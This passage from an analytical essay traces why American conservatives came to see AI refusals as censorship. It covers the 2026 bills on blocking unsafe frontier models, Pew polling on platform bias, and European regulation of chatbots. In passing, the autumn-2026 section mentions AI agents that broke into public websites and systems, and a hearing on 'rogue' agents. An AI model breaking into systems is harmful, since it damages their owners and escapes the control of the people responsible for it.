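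Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was using the First Amendment to defend its safety policy against a Republican administration while Republicans in Congress still described safety policies as a threat to free speech.

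### The autumn 2026 debate on advanced models

By September 2026 Congress was considering much stronger powers than the AI Safety Institute had ever had. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their own products posed existential risks, and AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Republicans and Democrats working together on several bills as a result. The main proposals that autumn differed in how much power they would give the government:

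| Proposal | Backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Senate draft | Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Let the government block certain unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
| November outline | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Require outside testing, and let the government block risky training |
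| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development |

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the leading companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

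David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Two years earlier Sacks had shared a clip of Andreessen calling AI a "censorship machine", but he attacked the plan on different grounds.

Sacks had a point. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new competitor could not, and McQue's account of chatbot laws shows that large companies do seek favourable wording. But Amodei's rules were for frontier developers, including Anthropic, and the proposed wait would slow its next model too. Whether a bill protected incumbents would depend on its details, such as the size of company it covers.

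Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest. Their bill, introduced in September but not enacted, would ban superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill reached too far into existing technology. Critics could also make a serious censorship argument against it, since a department that could prohibit a model would have enormous leverage over its developer.

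Trump's statements changed from month to month, but his reasons stayed much the same. In a 14 September post that Solender links to, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and likened it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history, and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He also complained that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, but he did not mention censorship.

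On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

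The House speaker, Mike Johnson, also made an economic argument, saying in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Hawley disagreed with both men. At a hearing on 30 September, he called for technology companies to be liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

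The leading Republican objections that autumn were therefore about growth, China and competition. The censorship argument had been more useful against Biden's officials than against Amodei, who was asking a Republican administration to regulate his own company. Republicans may return to the censorship argument if a Democratic administration runs the tests.

Cruz's change of position is the most informative. In 2025 his staff wanted Congress to restrict the renamed testing centre before considering any new AI regulation. A year later he was negotiating with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, over a bill that would let the government stop a model's release. Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) says in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would cover only the most advanced models and require developers to design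 them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Cruz wrote that the three senators were working on biological and nuclear threats.

A company might still soften its model's political answers to please officials who can delay a release. The draft would let companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, which helps against formal orders but not veiled threats. The JAWBONE Act, which Cruz's committee approved the same week, is aimed at such threats.

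In mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If Congress assigned that job to the Commerce Department's researchers, it would give real power to the office whose work Lutnick had linked to censorship fifteen months earlier.

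## Other explanations for the distrust of AI refusals

Ted Cruz told Mark Zuckerberg at a Senate hearing in April 2018 that many Americans saw a pattern of political bias and censorship at Facebook. That was almost two years before Facebook's first COVID-19 removals and more than four years before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 Cruz's staff used the lab-leak theory as their first example of a suppressed story, but Cruz had formed his opinion of technology companies before the pandemic.

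Pandemic content moderation caused someone's distrust of AI refusals if they would trust refusals more had platforms left pandemic posts alone. If they would object anyway and cite the moderation because it is a good example, it is a precedent rather than a cause. Citing it may still persuade other people or shape a bill, but a politician who loses an argument about one precedent can pick another precedent.

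Political scientists have the same difficulty with decisions about war. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong asked whether President Johnson's advisers used the Korean War to decide what to do in Vietnam or only to justify a decision they had already made. He studied what they told each other in private, and whether the lessons of Korea fitted the option they chose better than the options they rejected. He concluded that the comparison had influenced them.

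Nobody has published a comparable private record of how Republicans formed their views on AI, but their choices provide a partial test of whether the backlash over COVID-19 moderation shaped those views. The obvious lesson of the pandemic emails is that officials should not pressure companies over lawful speech. Harriet Hageman's bill and the JAWBONE Act follow that lesson, but Andrew Bailey ignored it when he threatened OpenAI.

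Research on the metaphors people use for AI also leaves the cause of distrust unclear. Cheng and Niederhoffer (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and humanlike they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. But thinking of AI as a thief may either cause distrust or result from it.

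### What Republicans believed before 2020

Pew has asked Americans four times how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". The shares below combine "very" and "somewhat" likely, except in the column for "very likely" alone, and each party includes independents who lean towards it:

| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Republicans, "very likely" | Democrats |
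|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2018 | 72% | 85% | 54% | 62% |
| June 2020 | 73% | 90% | 60% | 59% |
| April–May 2022 | 77% | 92% | 68% | 66% |
| February 2024 | 83% | 93% | 66% | 74% |

The 2018 figures, from Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies*, are the only ones from before the pandemic. Nearly all Republicans already believed that censorship was happening, and 64% thought that major technology companies favoured liberals over conservatives. By 2024 that share had risen only to 71%.

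A figure of 85% can't rise much, so the share who answered "very likely" is a better measure of a backlash. It rose by six points between 2018 and 2020 and by eight between 2020 and 2022. The second period included Facebook's vaccine rules and its ban on the claim that the virus was man-made, but also other disputes, so the pandemic may have added something to an older suspicion.

The share did not rise again by 2024, although House Republicans had spent the previous year publicising the pressure on platforms. Pew began its 2024 survey on 7 February, the day after Jim Jordan's hearing on AI censorship. Over the whole period, the belief that platforms censor grew more among Democrats than among Republicans. Eight points of the Democrats' increase came after the 2022 survey, which Pew conducted while Elon Musk was still trying to buy Twitter. Anger about the treatment of vaccine sceptics is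 unlikely to explain the increase among Democrats.

Republicans also doubted early on that companies could tell true posts from false ones. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* found that in June 2020, 84% of Republicans had little or no confidence in social media companies to decide which posts to label as inaccurate or misleading. That was eight months before Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made. Platforms were already removing posts promoting false cures, but the argument that summer was largely about Twitter's labels on President Trump's tweets. Trump had signed an executive order on "online censorship" that May, two days after Twitter added fact-checking links to his tweets about postal voting.

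Older suspicion of the platforms explains very well why many Republicans expected AI companies to be biased, but it explains less well why they blamed the government. In 2018 the usual complaint was that liberal employees in California disliked conservatives. The pandemic emails gave Republicans evidence of official pressure, and therefore a possible constitutional case.

### The laptop story and Trump's accounts

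In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from sharing the article, and Facebook reduced its reach while waiting for fact-checkers. Twitter reversed its decision within days, and other newspapers later authenticated some of the emails. Zuckerberg told Jordan in his August 2024 letter that Facebook should not have demoted the story.

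The laptop story is as good a precedent for complaints about AI as the lab leak, because in both cases companies restricted a claim that later gained credibility. If the laptop story had been the main influence, one would expect the complaints to concern elections and favouritism towards Democrats, and many do. Greg Lukianoff's poem test was about praise for politicians and Bailey's letters were about a ranking of presidents, and neither involved health.

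But the two episodes are hard to separate because the same politicians usually cite both. *Censorship's Next Frontier*, by the House Republicans' staff, does so too. Jordan chose the lab leak when he questioned Lukianoff, perhaps because suppressing questions about a disease's origin is easier to present as a wrong to everyone than suppressing a story that hurt one candidate.

Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Trump was still president, so his supporters could hardly blame the executive branch for this. Anger about the suspensions should have made conservatives want tighter control of the companies themselves.

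Pew's results from three months later are consistent with that. Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S.* reports that the share of conservative Republicans who wanted more government regulation of major technology companies fell from 59% in April 2021 to 35% in spring 2022. The share who wanted less regulation rose from 11% to 36%. The change of president does not explain this shift, because Biden was in office for both surveys. Musk's attempt to buy Twitter may have contributed, since he promised looser moderation and the return of Trump's account, which would not require a new law.

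Conservative Republicans became much less supportive of regulation, though almost all of them still believed that platforms censored people. People who distrust a company can evidently disagree about what the government should do about it, which may be why Republicans who share a complaint about AI bias have proposed such different laws.

Trump's suspensions were not much like AI refusals, because he lost his audience, whereas a chatbot user loses help with one request. They were more like being denied access to AI, which part of Hageman's bill addresses.

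### Diversity policies and slanted answers

Disputes over diversity policies explain the Trump administration's main action on AI bias better than the pandemic does. Trump's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases objected mostly to how models treat race and sex, and he justified it by citing diversity policies, not COVID-19. Brookings traces public attention to chatbots' political bias to Gemini's pictures of historical figures, not to any refusal about the virus. However, Marc Andreessen had complained about AI censorship more than a year before those pictures appeared, so they amplified an existing argument.

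The diversity explanation fits Congress less well. Jordan and Hageman presented the pandemic as where the problem began, and their proposed remedies concern pressure from officials. But the House Republicans also attacked the Biden administration's work on equity in AI, so they had at least two grievances.

Slanted answers are another reason for distrust, even for people who don't remember any earlier dispute. A conservative who asks a chatbot about gun control and gets only liberal arguments can conclude from the answer alone that the chatbot is biased. Complaints about slant continued even as models refused less, as we would expect if slanted answers cause distrust on their own. In August 2026, the Houston talk-radio station KTRH reported in *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026) that leading models "consistently favored left-leaning arguments", citing the *Washington Post*'s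 test.

Senators sometimes complained that a model had written something it should not have. In October 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing about officials who had "jawboned Big Tech into silencing Americans". Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws, Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) reports that Marsha Blackburn used the hearing to criticise Google because one of its models had generated false claims about her. She wanted protection from libel, which would require the model to withhold more.

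Attempts to avoid slant can also cause refusals. When a chatbot would not choose an answer in Brookings' political quizzes, the researchers pressed it up to five times. Gemini kept declining, saying that an AI has no political beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. When the researchers asked for ratings of the two parties from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot gave both 50 or gave no rating, but Gab's Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

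Declining to rate the parties is a reasonable way to stay neutral, and Brookings recommends encouraging more such refusals. But a user who already suspects censorship may see the refusal as a sign of another forbidden subject. Politicians who demand neutrality could therefore get more of the refusals they dislike.

### General distrust of large companies

Some of the reaction may have little to do with speech. Aaron Smith, who wrote Pew's 2018 study, told Fortune (2018) that Republicans tended to be more sceptical of large institutions generally, including the news media and universities. He thought right-wing commentators' attacks on the technology industry might also have influenced them. In the Pew study, only 28% of Americans trusted technology companies to do what is right most of the time or always.

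Republicans' general distrust of technology companies did not clearly deepen during the pandemic. In *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, Anderson (2024) found that 84% of Republicans thought social media companies had too much political power, compared with 82% in June 2020. The share who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country fell from 78% in July 2020 to 71% in February 2024. A lasting backlash against pandemic moderation should have raised that share, though Musk's changes to Twitter may have improved Republicans' opinion of social media enough to hide the effect.

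People who distrust technology companies often want them to restrict more, especially for children. In a survey of 9,750 adults in May and June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 78% supported requiring people to verify their age before using social media, up from 71% in 2023, and 85% supported requiring parental consent. General distrust explains the popularity of bills on children's chatbots much better than it explains anger at refusals. It may have made people more willing to believe accusations of censorship, but it doesn't explain why politicians complained about censorship rather than privacy or monopoly.

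Partisanship explains the timing of some complaints. Calvert (2025), in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech*, notes that only 28% of Republicans wanted the government to restrict false information in 2021, under Biden. If such opinions depend on which party holds the White House, Republicans would probably worry less about government influence over AI when Trump's officials exercise it, and most Republicans did accept his neutrality rules.

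### The European comparison

If pandemic moderation were enough to make people see AI refusals as censorship, the complaint should be common in Europe too. Facebook applied its COVID-19 rules worldwide, and European officials also pressed the platforms. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), another report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff, reproduces some of the correspondence. In October 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked TikTok how it would update its rules or moderation before the vaccines arrived. In December 2022 it asked several platforms about an American documentary on vaccines, and YouTube replied that it had removed the film.

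The staff interpret such questions as orders. That reading is too strong for some of the questions, but the companies did feel pressure. Google employees wrote that they "[didn't] really have a choice" about joining one set of supposedly voluntary meetings. The Commission also had a formal power that Biden's aides lacked, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets it fine a company up to 6% of its global revenue.

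British legislators have complained mostly that chatbots refuse too few requests. In March 2026 Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or helps someone choose a target. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), she said that eight of ten chatbots in a recent test would help plan shootings. The government's minister agreed with the aim but wanted to regulate chatbots by a different method. In Lords questions in November 2025, a speaker had complained that ChatGPT gave British teenagers dangerous advice on suicide and eating disorders.

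Both complaints relied on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group behind the 2021 "disinformation dozen" claim. American Republicans treat the group as part of the censorship they are fighting, while its findings were used in the Lords to argue for stricter rules.

Some British conservatives do connect chatbots with free speech. *‘Woke’ chatbots discriminate against free speech, according to new study* (Attenborough, 2024), written for the campaign group the Free Speech Union, reported that 23 of 24 models gave left-leaning answers to political questions. The group's founder, Toby Young, had also run a website opposing lockdowns, so complaints about lockdowns and chatbots can appeal to the same people. But this complaint about chatbots concerned political slant, and it came from campaigners, not from a parliamentary investigation.

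In Europe, officials may have contributed directly to refusals. Journalists and researchers found that chatbots would recommend disinformation as a campaign strategy, and the European Commission then asked the companies for information. According to *(S)elected Moderation*, by the European research group AI Forensics, Microsoft and Google later made their chatbots refuse questions about elections. In Washington, this sequence would probably have led to hearings on jawboning. AI Forensics instead tested whether the chatbots refused consistently, and found large differences between companies.

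Europeans also worry about political bias in AI, but they tend to see it as a reason for regulation. Before the Dutch election of 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority warned that several chatbots gave skewed voting advice and might be breaking the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* points out that the warning closely resembles the Trump administration's complaint. Chiappetta's *Navigating the AI frontier* (2023) studies the European Parliament's hearings on AI during the pandemic, where members discussed bias together with discrimination.

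The comparison suggests that pandemic moderation alone does not lead politicians to treat AI refusals as censorship. The pandemic may still have mattered in America because conservatives already distrusted the platforms and had a legal argument in the First Amendment. European countries have long restricted some speech that American law protects, so their politicians may find limits on chatbots less alarming, whatever they think of the lab leak. The comparison also relies on a few debates, which can't represent every party in Europe.

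American officials have taken the censorship argument to Europe. CBS News reported that JD Vance criticised the Digital Services Act in his Paris speech on AI for "policing so-called misinformation". In his Munich speech, *Remarks by the Vice President at the Munich Security Conference* (Vance, 2025), he clearly used the pandemic as a precedent, citing the lab leak as proof that America had censored people too. He mentioned it only briefly, and spent most of the speech on a cancelled Romanian election, European limits on speech, and migration.

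Jordan then extended the argument to chatbots, and in November 2025 he subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports his concern that EU, British and Brazilian measures against disinformation and harmful content could limit what Americans can express on AI platforms. His point about the reach of foreign rules is reasonable, because a company that trains one model for everyone may apply a European restriction worldwide. That would be a problem regardless of how platforms had moderated posts about COVID-19.

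The Commission's spokesman called the Republican staff's February 2026 report "pure nonsense" (Thunder, *Republican House Judiciary Committee Report Documents Political Censorship in EU*). Democrats on the committee had already answered an earlier report by arguing that the Digital Services Act makes companies remove illegal content, much as American law does with child abuse images and pirated material (House Judiciary Democrats, *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*). The Republican staff date the European campaign to 2015, before the pandemic, and attribute it to governments' fear of populist movements and of opposition to mass migration.
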